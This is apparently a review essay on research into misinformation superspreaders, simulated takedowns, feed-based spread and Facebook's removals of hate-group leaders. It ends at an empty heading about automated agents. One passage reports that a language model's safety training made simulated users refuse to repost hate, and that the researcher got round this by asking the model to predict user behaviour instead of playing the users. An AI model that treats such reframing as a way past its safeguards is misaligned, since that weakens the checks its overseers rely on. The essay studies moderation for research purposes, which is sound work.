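Sixteen people are too few to say much about who such users are. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, repeated the analysis for the 2020 election with 664,391 voters and found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake news. These "supersharers" had an average age of 58, 59% were women and 64% were registered Republicans.

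The 2016 study suggested that many supersharers used software to post automatically. The 2020 study checked for this with a bot detector and manual checks, and by looking at posting times and the apps that people tweeted from. At most about 7% of the supersharers were bots, so a detector that looks for automation would miss most of them. Supersharers' posting patterns looked like other people's, but they retweeted constantly, and retweets made up three quarters of the average supersharer's tweets.

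*Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2024) examines accounts that start cascades, unlike supersharers, who mainly pass on what others have written. A superspreader is an account responsible for a very large share of the spread of some kind of content. The researchers measured spread by counting retweets of each account's original posts. They took a 10% sample of all public tweets from January to October 2020 and kept those with links to any of 738 sources that fact-checkers considered unreliable, which left about 2.4 million tweets from 448,103 users.

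### Ranking superspreaders in advance

The researchers wanted to know whether a platform could pick out future superspreaders from past behaviour. They ranked 47,012 accounts on their activity in January and February, then measured how many retweets of unreliable content each account earned from March to October. They compared four rankings:

- Popularity, the account's number of followers.
- Influence, the total retweets of its posts linking to unreliable sources.
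- The h-index, borrowed from the measurement of scientists' careers. An account has an h-index of 3 if three of its posts with such links each received at least three retweets, but it doesn't have four with at least four. One post with 10,000 retweets gives an h-index of only 1, so the measure favours repeat offenders.
- Bot score, a program's estimate of how likely the account is to be automated.

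The researchers then ran a dismantling test, deleting accounts from the later data in ranked order and counting the retweets lost. Removing the top 10 accounts by h-index eliminated 34.6% of all retweets of unreliable content over the eight months, and removing the top 10 by influence eliminated 34.3%. The best possible choice of 10 accounts, made with knowledge of the later data, would have eliminated 38.1%. Removing the top 1,000 by either measure eliminated 73% to 78%.

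Removing the 10 accounts with the most followers eliminated almost none of the unreliable content. Removing accounts in order of bot score was even less effective, and most of the unreliable content remained after more than 2,000 removals. A few accounts can matter enormously, as epidemic theory holds, but Twitter would have found them by their record of spreading unreliable content, not by their number of connections.

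To see who the superspreaders were, DeVerna and colleagues combined the top 181 accounts by h-index with the top 181 by influence, which gave 250 different accounts. They could classify 232 of these. Twitter had already suspended 111, and another 17 no longer existed. Of the 104 still active, 54 were mainly political, and 49 of those were conservative. Another 19 belonged to media outlets or people connected with them. The active accounts included the television host Sean Hannity, the anti-vaccination group Children's Health Defense and Donald Trump Jr., as well as less famous people with a median of about 14,000 followers.

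### Would removing them stop the spread?

Supersharers posted 80% of the links to fake news, but measures aimed at them would probably prevent a smaller share of people's exposure. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues think such measures could prevent a large part of it, but in their data only 5.2% of the voters on Twitter followed a supersharer. For those followers, supersharers supplied an average of 24.4% of the fake news available from the accounts they followed, and they were the only source for just 11.3% of followers. Someone who posts fifty links a day to the same few hundred people adds fifty to the count of shares without reaching anyone new. The 24.4% is not a strict upper limit, since followers may pass the links on, but three quarters of supersharers' tweets were retweets of posts that would still be there after a takedown.

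The dismantling test measures something closer to spread, because it counts retweets and credits them to the account that wrote the post. If that account had never posted, none of those retweets could have happened. But the test only subtracts retweets and doesn't model what users would do next. Someone else could have posted the same article, and a suspended user could have opened a new account. Twitter's removal of 70,000 accounts in January 2021 gives some evidence of what happens in practice.

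The test shows that superspreaders of unreliable content tend to remain superspreaders for at least eight months. About 13% of the later retweets went to accounts that had posted no such content in January or February, so no ranking based on those months could have included them. A single harmful story is harder to stop using a general ranking, because the accounts at the top may not be spreading it.

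The rankings may also be out of date. X has since cut much of its moderation staff and disbanded its election integrity team, and its users have changed. People can still reshare posts, so a small number of accounts may well still spread most false stories, but they could be quite different accounts. No replication on X from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested either the comparison of true and false stories or the ranking of superspreaders. The nearest recent work, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, published in 2025, measures the depth, breadth and structural virality of cascades on X, but does so to study the effect of corrections written by users. It finds that these notes substantially reduced engagement with the posts they corrected.

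Removing superspreaders would also remove a lot of other content. For the median account chosen by h-index, only 7% of links went to unreliable sources, and for the median account chosen by influence, 3%. The means were higher, at 22% and 17%, because a minority of accounts linked to little besides unreliable sources. These figures cover only accounts that were still active, and the suspended ones may have had higher percentages. The researchers rated whole websites, not individual articles, so some of the "unreliable" links led to accurate reporting.

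Limiting how much people can post would be less drastic than banning them. In a simulation by Grinberg and colleagues, capping each user at 20 political links a day cut fake news content by 32% and affected only 1% of the content posted by people who weren't supersharers. With a cap, a platform also wouldn't have to decide whom to ban.

That decision is harder because many superspreaders are prominent. According to *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter*, verified accounts, whose owners' identities Twitter had confirmed, made up less than 6% of the accounts posting unreliable content about vaccines but received about 34% of the retweets of that content. Of the 250 superspreaders, 48 were verified, yet verified accounts made up only 3% of those that Twitter suspended. DeVerna and colleagues suspect that platforms avoid acting against well-known people for fear of bad publicity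 and political pressure. Software that followed the rankings with no exception for prominent accounts would have suspended the official accounts of the Democratic and Republican parties in an election year.

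## Takedowns tested in simulation: the 2020 US election and Bluesky in 2026

The dismantling test on superspreaders only subtracted retweets from old data. In a simulation, other accounts can keep spreading the story, and researchers can test both takedowns and milder measures on it. Two studies have done this with data from real cascades, one on Twitter during the 2020 US presidential election and the other on Bluesky in early 2026. The Bluesky study used a language model to predict what each user would do. Both studies removed accounts only in simulation, following rules the researchers had written.

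### A model of election rumours

In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) began with 430 false or misleading stories that dozens of analysts had catalogued during the election. They wrote search terms for each story, which matched 23 million tweets from 10.8 million accounts. They then picked out "events", periods when posting about a story rose and fell quickly, and kept the 454 that their model could fit. These contained about 10.5 million posts.

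The model works in steps of five minutes and tracks a hidden quantity called virality, which represents how visible the story is on Twitter at that moment:

virality = (previous virality × decay) + logarithm of the combined followers of everyone who has just posted

expected number of new posts = exp(a + b × virality)

Virality fades faster as an event gets older, because people have already seen the story or moved on to another. The researchers estimated a, b and the decay separately for each event. A simulation starts with the real posts from the first few minutes and predicts how many will follow. It gives each new post a follower count drawn from the accounts that really posted at that point, then repeats the calculation. This preserves the advantage of large accounts that tend to post early.

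Bak-Coleman and colleagues left the follower graph out of their model because Twitter's algorithm decides which posts people see, so nobody outside the company knows the true network. The model can therefore test the removal of named accounts but not network traversal.

Without any intervention, the simulations produced about 10.8 million posts, close to the real total. This match is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it seems, because the researchers had already dropped the events that the model could not reproduce, and they capped each five-minute step at twice the real number of posts.

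The table below shows the main results. Reductions are in total posts about the stories, and each measure applies to every event unless otherwise noted.

| Measure | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Remove all posts about the story from 30 minutes on | 93.8% |
| Remove all posts about the story from four hours on | 55.6% |
| Cut virality by 10% from four hours on | 45.3% |
| Nudge that reduces sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
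| Nudge that reduces sharing by 20% | 40.3% |
| Ban verified accounts after three stories | 12.7% |
| Modest package of all these measures | 53.3% |
| Stronger package | 63.0% |

### Speed and coverage

Removal in this model stops all discussion of a story at a chosen moment, so the first two rows also show how quickly the stories spread. About 6% of posts appeared in the first half-hour and 44% in the first four hours. A platform that takes four hours to check a claim is therefore too late to prevent almost half of the posts.

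A real platform would have even less time. The researchers found the start of each event by looking back from its peak to when posting was below 5% of the peak rate. Moderators watching a story live don't know how high the peak will be, so they will usually notice the event later.

The table's figures also depend on the platform catching every story. If it acts on only one in five, chosen at random, removal after 30 minutes prevents about 19% of posts overall, and removal after four hours about 11%. Platforms may act on even fewer than one in five. *It's the Algorithm*, a field study of measures against misinformation, notes that only a small fraction of misinformation qualifies for removal.

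A virality circuit breaker is a milder measure in which the platform slows a fast-moving story, for example by no longer recommending it, while moderators decide what to do. In the model, cutting virality by 10% after four hours works almost as well as removing everything at that point.

However, most of this large effect from a small measure comes from the logarithm in the formula. Suppose the people who post in one five-minute step have a million followers between them. The logarithm of a million is 13.8. A 10% circuit breaker lowers that to 12.4, the logarithm of about 250,000, which is roughly equivalent to hiding the story from three quarters of its audience. A 10% nudge, which the model treats as a 10% cut in everyone's followers, lowers the 13.8 by only 0.1, so the two measures differ greatly in strength. No platform has a control that lowers virality by 10%.

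Nudges are prompts that encourage people to think before they share, such as a reminder to consider whether a headline is accurate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite experiments in which such prompts improved people's discernment by 10% to 20%. In the model, a nudge's total effect is larger than its effect on any one person, because when somebody decides not to share a post, that also prevents the later posts it would have led to.

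### Bans in the election model

The researchers first tested a ban on 1,504 accounts whose posts were no longer available in late January 2021, after Twitter had removed several repeat offenders following the attack on the US Capitol. The paper reports a reduction of 30%, with an 89% credible interval of 10.2% to 22.7%. The estimate should lie inside its own interval, so at least one of these numbers is almost certainly wrong.

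Bak-Coleman and colleagues also tested a three-strikes rule, which removes an account from all later events once it has posted on three separate stories. Retweets and quotes count as strikes too, because otherwise a large account could avoid the rule by promoting posts from small, disposable accounts. Applying the rule only to verified accounts reduces posts by 12.7% (interval 2.3% to 23%). If the rule instead applies to accounts above a follower threshold, it has a pronounced effect only when that threshold is as low as about 10,000. They conclude that bans would have to remove tens of thousands of users to be effective.

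This seems to conflict with DeVerna and colleagues' finding that ten superspreaders received more than a third of all retweets of unreliable content. The results differ partly because, in the election model, a story can keep spreading through anyone else who posts about it. The election study also counts all discussion of a story, much of which never came from a superspreader.

The modest package combines several measures:

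- A 10% circuit breaker after two hours, for 5% of stories.
- Removal of a fifth of those stories after four hours.
- A 10% nudge for everyone.
- The bans from early 2021, and three strikes for accounts that are verified or have more than 100,000 followers.

The nudge and the bans must account for nearly all of the reduction, because even deleting 5% of the stories completely would prevent only about 5% of posts on average. If the nudge, the bans and the three-strikes rule for verified accounts acted independently, their combined reduction would be about 55%, assuming the doubtful 30% figure is correct. The package achieves 53.3%, so the measures don't appear to strengthen one another. The paper's reason for combining them is that each can stay mild.

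The model doesn't measure the loss of lawful posts. Its data contain only tweets that matched the search terms for a false story, so the simulation leaves out a banned user's other tweets. The search terms can also match tweets from anyone who discussed the story. Suppose a verified reporter corrects three election rumours using the search terms. The three-strikes rule would ban her, and the simulation would count the loss of her next correction as a reduction in misinformation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that bans and removals restrict free expression, and they show how many accounts each threshold would remove, but not how many of those accounts had spread a falsehood.

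### Facebook's circuit breaker in the same election

Facebook used a "virality circuit breaker" in 2020 as one of several emergency measures around the election. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) studied about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. Unlike most outside researchers, they had internal data on from whom people reshared each post and how many people saw it.

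From July to the start of December, the number of large misinformation cascades, those with at least 100 reshares, fell by about 90%. Large political cascades fell by about 70% and large cascades of all kinds by about 30%. Views of misinformation dropped to almost nothing just before election day, jumped the day after, and rose again in December as Facebook withdrew its emergency measures.

The 70% fall in political cascades suggests a side effect that the election model leaves out, because political posts are mostly lawful and interest in politics normally grows before an election. But the study can't establish how much of either fall Facebook caused. The decline began months before the emergency measures, and several of those measures started at around the same time. Meta also did not give the academic researchers the further details they requested.

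The study also found that Facebook reduced the visibility of pages and groups that repeatedly posted misinformation, but not of ordinary users, who had started 89% of the large cascades that fact-checkers rated false. Pages were the obvious target because they can have millions of followers, but focusing on them may have left misinformation to spread from friend to friend instead. Facebook extended the penalties to individual users in 2021.

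### Language models as Bluesky users

The second simulation includes a network and a harmless story for comparison. For *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, Huang (2026) collected the 2,000 most reposted English posts on Bluesky between 1 January and 12 April 2026. Two OpenAI models searched these posts for hate speech and narrowed them to 12 candidates, and manual inspection of those produced three main cases. Cascade A was hostile to transgender people, B to Muslims, and C to diversity programmes. The comparison was a popular post about entertainment.

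None of the three hateful posts used slurs or called for harm. Huang classes them as implicit hate speech, which presents hostility as concern or as an argument about merit or security. Some of this would be lawful political speech in many countries, so a post the study calls hateful did not necessarily break a platform's rules.

For each cascade, Huang collected everyone who had reposted the post and mapped which of them followed one another. Huang used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each person's community, view of the topic, account type, and level of past engagement with hateful content, based on their profile and up to 30 recent posts. In the simulation, the same model estimates the chance that a person will repost, given these labels, the post, and how many of the accounts they follow have already reposted it. A random draw with that probability then decides whether they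 do.

Huang had first asked the model to play each user, but because of its safety training, the simulated users reposted hateful content only 0% to 5% of the time, compared with 92% for harmless content. Huang solved this by asking the model to predict what each user would do instead.

The new instructions, however, supply much of the behaviour that the simulation is supposed to reveal. They specify that hostile users with a record of toxic engagement repost inflammatory content 70% to 95% of the time, and that sympathetic users repost it 20% to 50% of the time to criticise it. Nearly all the simulated reposters were hostile, but this is unimpressive because GPT-4o-mini had labelled over 97% of the real reposters hostile. Simpler models that did not use the post's content matched the real share slightly better.

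Researchers who use such simulations generally treat them as a way to choose ideas for later testing on people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) treat their own experiment this way in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, where 13,835 simulated users read feeds of real tweets. They compared one result, the effect of adding news to a feed, with an experiment on people, and the effect was in the same direction in both. Huang compared the simulated cascades with real ones but did not check the effects of the interventions against an experiment on people.

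### Four ways to slow the Bluesky cascades

Huang tested holding posts back, removing accounts, adding warning labels, and cutting off reposts beyond a certain distance from the original. "Benign collateral" is how much each measure shrinks the entertainment cascade.

| Measure | Effect on hateful cascades | Effect on the harmless cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the post for 30 minutes | 0.7% smaller | 0.03% smaller |
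| Hold the post for six hours | 42% smaller | 13% smaller |
| Remove the 10% of accounts most engaged with toxic content | B and C 7.5% to 12.9% smaller, A larger | 5.7% smaller |
| Add a warning label | 19.6% larger on average | 29.7% smaller |
| Allow only reposts directly from the original | 11.7% smaller | 74% smaller |

The figures for the six-hour hold, which are the best of those tested, depend on a doubtful assumption. Huang simulated each cascade without a hold, gave every repost a time based on real delays, and deleted the reposts from the first six hours. This assumes that people who would have reposted in that period never do, but many would see the post when it appeared and repost it then. The 42% is therefore closer to the share of the spread that happens in the first six hours than to the share a hold would prevent. Moderators could review the post during the hold, but then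 the benefit would come from deleting it. Huang also considers such long holds impractical.

Warning labels made the hateful cascades grow by 1.7% to 54.9%. Huang compares this to the implied-truth effect, in which labels on some false headlines make people trust the unlabelled ones more. That effect concerns unlabelled posts, but here the labelled posts themselves spread further. Huang also suggests that the label draws hostile users' attention. A simpler explanation could be that the label marks the post as possibly hateful, and the language model's instructions describe hostile users as readily sharing inflammatory posts.

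Huang repeated the test with five wordings in three positions. Cascade A grew every time, by 29% to 48%, while B barely changed and C grew by 2% on average. These tests included the original wording in its original position, but none reached the first test's 54.9%. Results can evidently vary by several percentage points between sets of runs, as much as the gap between 7.5% and 12.9% in the removal test.

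### How much better is this than removing accounts at random?

Huang did not test random removal, but removing a random 10% of accounts should shrink every cascade, hateful or harmless, by at least about 10%. On average, those accounts would have made 10% of the reposts in the simulation. Removing them also prevents reposts by anyone who would have reposted only because of them.

| Removing 10% of accounts | Hateful cascades B and C | Harmless cascade |
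|---|---|---|
| Most engaged with toxic content (Huang's simulation) | 7.5% to 12.9% smaller | 5.7% smaller |
| At random (minimum from the argument above) | about 10% smaller | about 10% smaller |

By this measure, targeting gave little or no advantage against the hateful cascades, and on one of them it did worse than the minimum for random removal. It did less damage to the harmless post, which lost 5.7% instead of 10% or more. This difference is uncertain because it comes from a single harmless cascade. When Huang replaced the language model GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3.5-9B, that cascade changed by about 378 accounts, roughly twice the number the takedown removed from it.

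Targeted removal did little because it chose people by their history, which doesn't show their position in the network. Someone who engages with a lot of toxic content may have no followers among the other reposters, so removing them prevents one repost at most. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' bans avoid part of this problem by focusing on accounts with large audiences.

Cascade A grew after the removals, which Huang attributes to the fragility of a sparse network. Removing accounts can't make the average cascade larger in an ordinary contagion model, but it could in Huang's simulation, because the language model's output also depends on which communities have already reposted the post. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, though, because Cascade A could reach at most 182 people through follower links and Huang ran the main simulations only three times per cascade, so a few extra reposts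 would show up as growth.

The 5.7% also leaves out most of the collateral damage, because it measures only how much less the entertainment post spreads and ignores the effects on the people removed. All the simulated users had reposted the post in question, so the simulation can't show how many uninvolved users a platform-wide ban would catch. It also leaves out anything else the removed users might have written.

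### What follower links miss

To see how far follower links could carry each post, Huang ran a simple contagion model in which every link passed the post on with certainty. Starting from the original poster, the model reached these shares of the people who had really reposted it:

| Cascade | Reachable through follower links | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A (transgender people) | 182 of 2,241 | 8% |
| B (Muslims) | 407 of 2,714 | 15% |
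| C (diversity programmes) | 712 of 2,929 | 24% |
| Entertainment | 3,400 of 3,919 | 87% |

No simulation that uses only these links can do better, whatever chance of transmission it assumes. Most people who reposted the hateful posts must have found them in some other way. Huang thinks algorithmic feeds are the most likely route, although the study has no record of what users saw. People could also have found the posts through search, quotes or links from other websites, and some may have changed whom they followed before Huang collected the data.

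An agent that started from the hateful posters and moved only along follower links would find at most 1,301 of the 7,884 people in the three cascades, or about 17%. The same agent would find 87% of the people who shared the harmless post. A platform can avoid missing people by listing everyone who reposted something, which is easy, but the list doesn't show who passed the post to whom. If a feed spread the post, suspending the people on the list will do little to stop others from seeing it.

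In that case, the more direct remedy is to change the feed. A platform can move a post down without removing anyone's account, and *It's the Algorithm* describes reducing algorithmic reach as something platforms routinely do but seldom discuss. In Li and colleagues' simulation, two news posts drew about seven times as much engagement at or near the top of a 40-post feed as in random positions, though the exact figure may partly reflect how language models read long prompts.

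The feed problem extends beyond Bluesky. DeVerna and colleagues cite figures showing that people spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. An epidemic threshold calculated from a platform's follower graph becomes less applicable as the platform relies more on recommendations.

### Cutting spread by depth

Feeds also distort Huang's result for cutting off reposts after one step. The study links each reposter to the most recent earlier reposter they follow, or to the original poster if they follow none. People who found a post through a feed therefore appear to have reposted it straight from the source, and the hateful cascades look like stars. The 11.7% figure is exactly the average share of reposts not linked directly to the original in the three real cascades, and 74% is that share in the harmless one. The test therefore reflects only the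 shape of the inferred trees and adds no independent evidence about what a depth limit would do.

A depth limit that mainly affects harmless entertainment on another platform could mainly affect misinformation on Facebook. González-Bailón and colleagues found that misinformation on Facebook travelled in deeper chains than other posts, even among cascades of equal size. On Twitter, however, the differences in shape almost disappeared once researchers matched cascades by size.

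*Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked internal Facebook memo, describes a plan to test two similar measures. A "reshare speed limit" slows posts that are moving quickly from person to person, and a "reshare depth demotion" reduces the distribution of reshares two or more steps from the original. Facebook intended these for crises in countries at risk of violence. Because neither measure requires a judgement about content, both can work where the company has few fact-checkers and weak classifiers. An employee reported in comments under the memo that depth demotion had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. The planned test would also have measured the effect on "essential content", an outcome missing from the election model.

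In 2020 WhatsApp introduced a related rule for private messages, under which users could forward a message that had already been forwarded many times to only one chat at a time. It then reported a 70% fall in such messages, according to The Star's *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70%* (2020). The figure covers all such messages, which WhatsApp acknowledged included helpful information and jokes. The limit also misses some copies of the same content. *Don’t Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) found that 59% of duplicated content marked as forwarded many times also had copies without the mark.

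Neither simulation includes displacement to other platforms. In late 2020, Twitter blocked users from retweeting, liking or replying to about 456 tweets. People posted screenshots and copies on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, according to Popular Science's *Twitter’s efforts to tackle misleading tweets just made them thrive elsewhere*. This does not prove that the block caused the spread elsewhere, because the tweets Twitter chose to block may have been the ones most likely to spread anyway.

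### Three more cascades, and a weak detector

Three hateful cascades are too few to show what is typical, so Huang collected three more from the borderline candidates. Three of the four main findings, including the near-universal hostility and the star shape, held in all three original hateful cascades but in none of the new ones. The fourth, that reposts tended to link people with similar levels of toxic engagement, held in two of the originals and one of the new ones. The new cascades had longer chains and looked more like the entertainment cascade. Huang attributes these differences to condemnation provoked by the new cascades' openly confrontational posts. Huang does not report intervention tests on the new cascades.

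One of these cascades shows how badly a takedown based on reposts could go wrong. Its original post combined transgender symbols with violent imagery. Of the 2,536 people who reposted it, GPT-4o-mini labelled 23 as hostile to transgender people and 1,389 as supportive. If those labels are right, an agent that suspended every reposter would remove about 60 supporters for each hostile user. Huang did not have people check a sample of the labels, but a very large number would have to be wrong for such a takedown to be accurate.

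The system would also need to find the right posts to start from. Huang tested the GPT-4o detector on 133 posts, only three of which were genuine hate speech. It caught one, missed the two that had started Cascades A and B, and wrongly flagged one other post, a satire of anti-Muslim reasoning. This gave it a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.33. Its overall accuracy was 97.7%, the same as a detector that never flagged anything would have scored. Three cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do much better.

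## Facebook's six removals of hate-group leaders

Real users resent takedowns, look for banned friends and open new accounts, but simulations leave out these reactions. Facebook has records of how some real users behaved. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six operations in which the company removed the core members of banned hate organizations, several hundred at a time. Human investigators chose the accounts to remove. Thomas and Wahedi then examined what happened to the organizations' audience, who kept their accounts.

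### How the operations worked

Facebook calls these operations strategic network disruptions. According to Facebook's *An Update on Combating Hate and Dangerous Organizations* (2020), its staff adapted the method from their work against coordinated networks of deceptive accounts. They look for signs that a banned organization is active, investigate the accounts, pages and groups connected with it, and remove them all at once. Most of Facebook's enforcement against dangerous organizations is routine removal of content. In an October 2022 update, the company described disruptions as a response to threats that "automation or content moderation alone might miss".

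Thomas and Wahedi do not name the organizations, and their paper gives the number as four in one place and six in another. In June 2020, Facebook announced a disruption that shows how much work such a removal can involve, though it may not be one of the six. It targeted a violent network within the boogaloo movement, a loose collection of American anti-government activists who expect a civil war. Facebook says in *Banning a Violent Network in the US* (2020) that it had followed the movement closely since 2019. The company's evidence included events outside Facebook, such as protests and several attacks that officials had linked to the movement.

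Facebook removed 220 Facebook accounts, 95 Instagram accounts, 28 pages and 106 groups that made up the network. It also removed more than 400 groups and 100 pages that hosted similar content but were run by people outside the network. The investigators had therefore separated members of the network from people who merely posted similar content, which is hard to do from links and similarities alone.

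### Why remove everyone at once?

Suppose Facebook removes a group's five organizers one week at a time. The first can return under a new name, and the other four can introduce the new account to the old audience. They can also tell everyone to move to a messaging app before their own accounts disappear. If Facebook removes all five on the same day, nobody is left to redirect the audience. Thomas and Wahedi add that returning members have to change their language to avoid detection, which makes it harder to recognise one another. Occasional readers may never hear from the organization again, though devoted followers may search for it elsewhere.

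In the epidemic models, a removed hub that returns with all its links undoes much of the benefit of removing it. Simultaneous removal is meant to make anyone who returns start without those links.

However, the study does not show that removing people all at once worked better than removing them gradually. It compares groups that Facebook had removed with groups it had not yet removed, and Thomas and Wahedi leave the comparison with gradual removal to future research. Facebook also did not always manage to remove everyone at once. *Facebook takes down Proud Boys, American Guard accounts connected to protests* (Mosk and Osborne, 2020) describes an operation against two far-right groups that began on 30 May 2020, ended on 16 June and removed 1,100 Facebook and Instagram accounts. According to SBS's *Facebook has removed hundreds of right-wing accounts*, almost 900 of them were removed in the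 second round, so most of the people affected had 17 days' warning.

### Separating the removals from the news

Views of hateful content rose sharply during the study, when protests began over the killing of George Floyd by police. A simple comparison of the days before and after a removal would have mixed the removal's effect with that of the protests. Thomas and Wahedi therefore used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which makes use of the removals' different dates.

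Suppose audience A sees 5.0 hateful items a day before Facebook removes its group and 5.3 afterwards. Over the same days, audience B, whose group is still on Facebook, goes from 5.0 to 5.8. If the news would have added 0.8 to A's figure too, the removal reduced A's exposure by half an item a day (0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5), even though A's figure rose. When Facebook later removes B's group, an audience whose group remains can serve as the comparison for B.

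This works only if both audiences would have changed by the same amount without the removal, which researchers call the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can test this assumption directly, but views of hateful content had followed similar trends in all six Facebook audiences before the first removal. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) makes the same assumption when it compares banned influencers with those banned later.

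A group's audience was everyone who, in the month before the removal, had seen more than four different posts by the removed members or had interacted with them directly. Thomas and Wahedi took a random 10% of each audience, 26,359 people in total, and used 44 days of daily data on them. The sixth removal came too late for this period, so its audience served only as a comparison.

The researchers counted a post or comment as hateful if it scored above a threshold on Facebook's hate speech classifier. As a check, they used a dictionary of slurs, organisation names and phrases typical of the groups' ideologies, and got similar results. Both methods can miss coded language, so if people switched to less recognisable terms after a removal, the measured fall in hate would overstate the real one.

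### What the audience saw and did

After a removal, people saw on average nearly 0.5 fewer hateful items a day, a fall of just under 10% from about 4.9. If the same average applied to the full audiences of roughly 260,000 people, there would be more than 100,000 fewer views of hateful items a day, a large drop for removing at most a few thousand accounts.

The audience saw less hateful content partly because the removed members could no longer post, but it also saw less from everyone else. Thomas and Wahedi conclude that the organizations had been pushing hate towards people who were not looking for it. The removed members may also have helped other people's hateful posts spread, for instance by commenting on them. The published results do not separate these explanations.

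Results differed greatly between people who had often seen the removed members' posts and people who rarely had, which the averages don't show. The researchers divided the audience by how many of these posts each person had viewed in the two weeks before the first removal. The "most engaged" were the top quarter of viewers, and the "least engaged" had seen none.

| Outcome over the 44-day study | Whole audience | Least engaged | Most engaged |
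|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content seen | Nearly half an item less per day | Less | More |
| Hateful content produced | Slightly less | Less | More |
| Contact with others in the audience | Less | Less | More, but a smaller share of all their contact |

The removals evidently changed what people saw more than how they behaved. People wrote slightly less hateful content, but they also wrote less of everything, so the hateful share did not change. The removals also had no average effect on hateful interactions, either within the audience or with outsiders.

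The most engaged people at first saw and produced more hate, both in absolute terms and as a share of their activity. To find out whether this lasted, Thomas and Wahedi extended the data to 73 days. Facebook had removed the sixth group by then, so they drew new comparison groups from random Facebook users who were about as active as the audiences and had similar but not identical interests. Over this longer period, the removals also reduced the hate that the most engaged people saw and produced. Thomas and Wahedi describe this initial backlash as reversing within two months.

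The sixth removal does not seem to explain the reversal, since the estimates for nearly every organization moved in the same direction. The most engaged people may instead have reacted more strongly to the protests than the comparison users did, then calmed down as the protests faded. The statistical models are meant to adjust for such differences, but the comparison users had not been following hate groups. The backlash itself is also a little uncertain, because it did not appear in one of the alternative models.

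### Reasons for caution

Both authors worked at Meta, which has an interest in showing that its bans work, and outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis because the company does not share the individual-level data. However, the authors did publish the backlash and the weak results on production, which do not flatter the company.

The small number of operations limits the study more than its large number of people suggests. Everyone in one audience experienced the same removal on the same day, so an unrelated event affecting one group could shift the results for thousands of people at once. Thomas and Wahedi adjusted their margins of error for this, but they still had only six operations. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, counts 14 Facebook disruptions against 23 banned organizations since October 2019, but Thomas and Wahedi say that only six comparable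 ones took place in their study period.

They also argue that the timing of each removal depended on when investigators had enough evidence, not on how the group or its audience was behaving. But Facebook told Mosk and Osborne that it had "accelerated" the operation against the Proud Boys and American Guard after members discussed taking weapons to protests. It is not known whether the study included these groups. If Facebook tended to act when a group was unusually active, the estimated effect of removal would be too large if the audience would have calmed down anyway, and too small if activity would have kept rising.

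The data cover only Facebook, so they cannot show how much hate moved to other platforms. Thomas and Wahedi think the backlash is evidence that followers had nowhere else to go at first, because otherwise the followers would have become less active on Facebook. This is weak evidence, since angry followers could have become more active on Facebook and another platform at once.

Seventy-three days is also short compared with how long extremist movements can last. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, found 110 boogaloo groups created on Facebook after the June 2020 ban, some with more than 1,000 members, according to MyJoyOnline. The groups had escaped detection through simple name changes. In 2022, the Tech Transparency Project reported new signs of boogaloo activity. Meta removed Proud Boys accounts again that year, and Fortune (2022) noted that the company's earlier bans had not always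 worked. The groups may have come back with smaller audiences, but nobody appears to have measured this.

Other research supports the distinction between close and casual followers. In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu and Hutchings (2023) studied Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum that several technology companies tried to force offline in 2022. About 87% of its casual users left, but half of its core members stayed. In *Subdued but Unbroken*, Zhong and Zhang examined 12 million tweets by about 9,000 Proud Boys supporters before and after Twitter banned the group in August 2018. The ban did little to reduce the supporters' cohesion, as judged by their shared activity, contact with one another and sense of belonging.

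The Twitter result partly conflicts with Thomas and Wahedi's finding that on Facebook even the closest followers eventually saw and produced less hate. The two results could both be true, because supporters can produce less hate and still feel that they belong together, and because the two platforms connect people differently. The case for removing leaders is strongest when the aim is to protect people on the edge of a movement, and much weaker when the aim is to break up its core.

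Facebook has also changed since 2020. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that a campaign group found hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The average of 4.9 hateful items a day is therefore a poor guide to what such an audience would see now.

### Mistakes the study could not detect

Thomas and Wahedi measured how the audience changed. They did not measure whether the investigators had identified the right people, so an operation that wrongly removed a hundred innocent users along with the leaders could have produced the same results.

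Over one evening in June 2020, Facebook mistakenly suspended people connected with skinhead culture, including anti-racist skinheads and Neville Staple, a Black singer with the ska band The Specials, which had campaigned for racial unity since the 1970s. The suspensions affected hundreds of people, according to the BBC's *Facebook removes The Specials page 'over skinhead links'*, and Staple and his wife lost their pages for about 24 hours. Rosen, a Facebook vice president, said the mistake happened while the company was trying to remove "several networks of bad actors" (Gizmodo, 2020).

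Facebook did not explain how it had selected the accounts. The Staples blamed an algorithm, and one Reddit user guessed that following an anti-racist skinhead group had been enough to get an account suspended. The error may have been unrelated to the six operations. But an operation typically removed several hundred core members, so if hundreds of wrongful suspensions came from a single operation, its error rate would be very high. Appeals would not have given a reliable count of such errors, because Facebook could not always offer them that spring, when the pandemic had sent many of its reviewers home.

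### What an automated agent would have to reproduce

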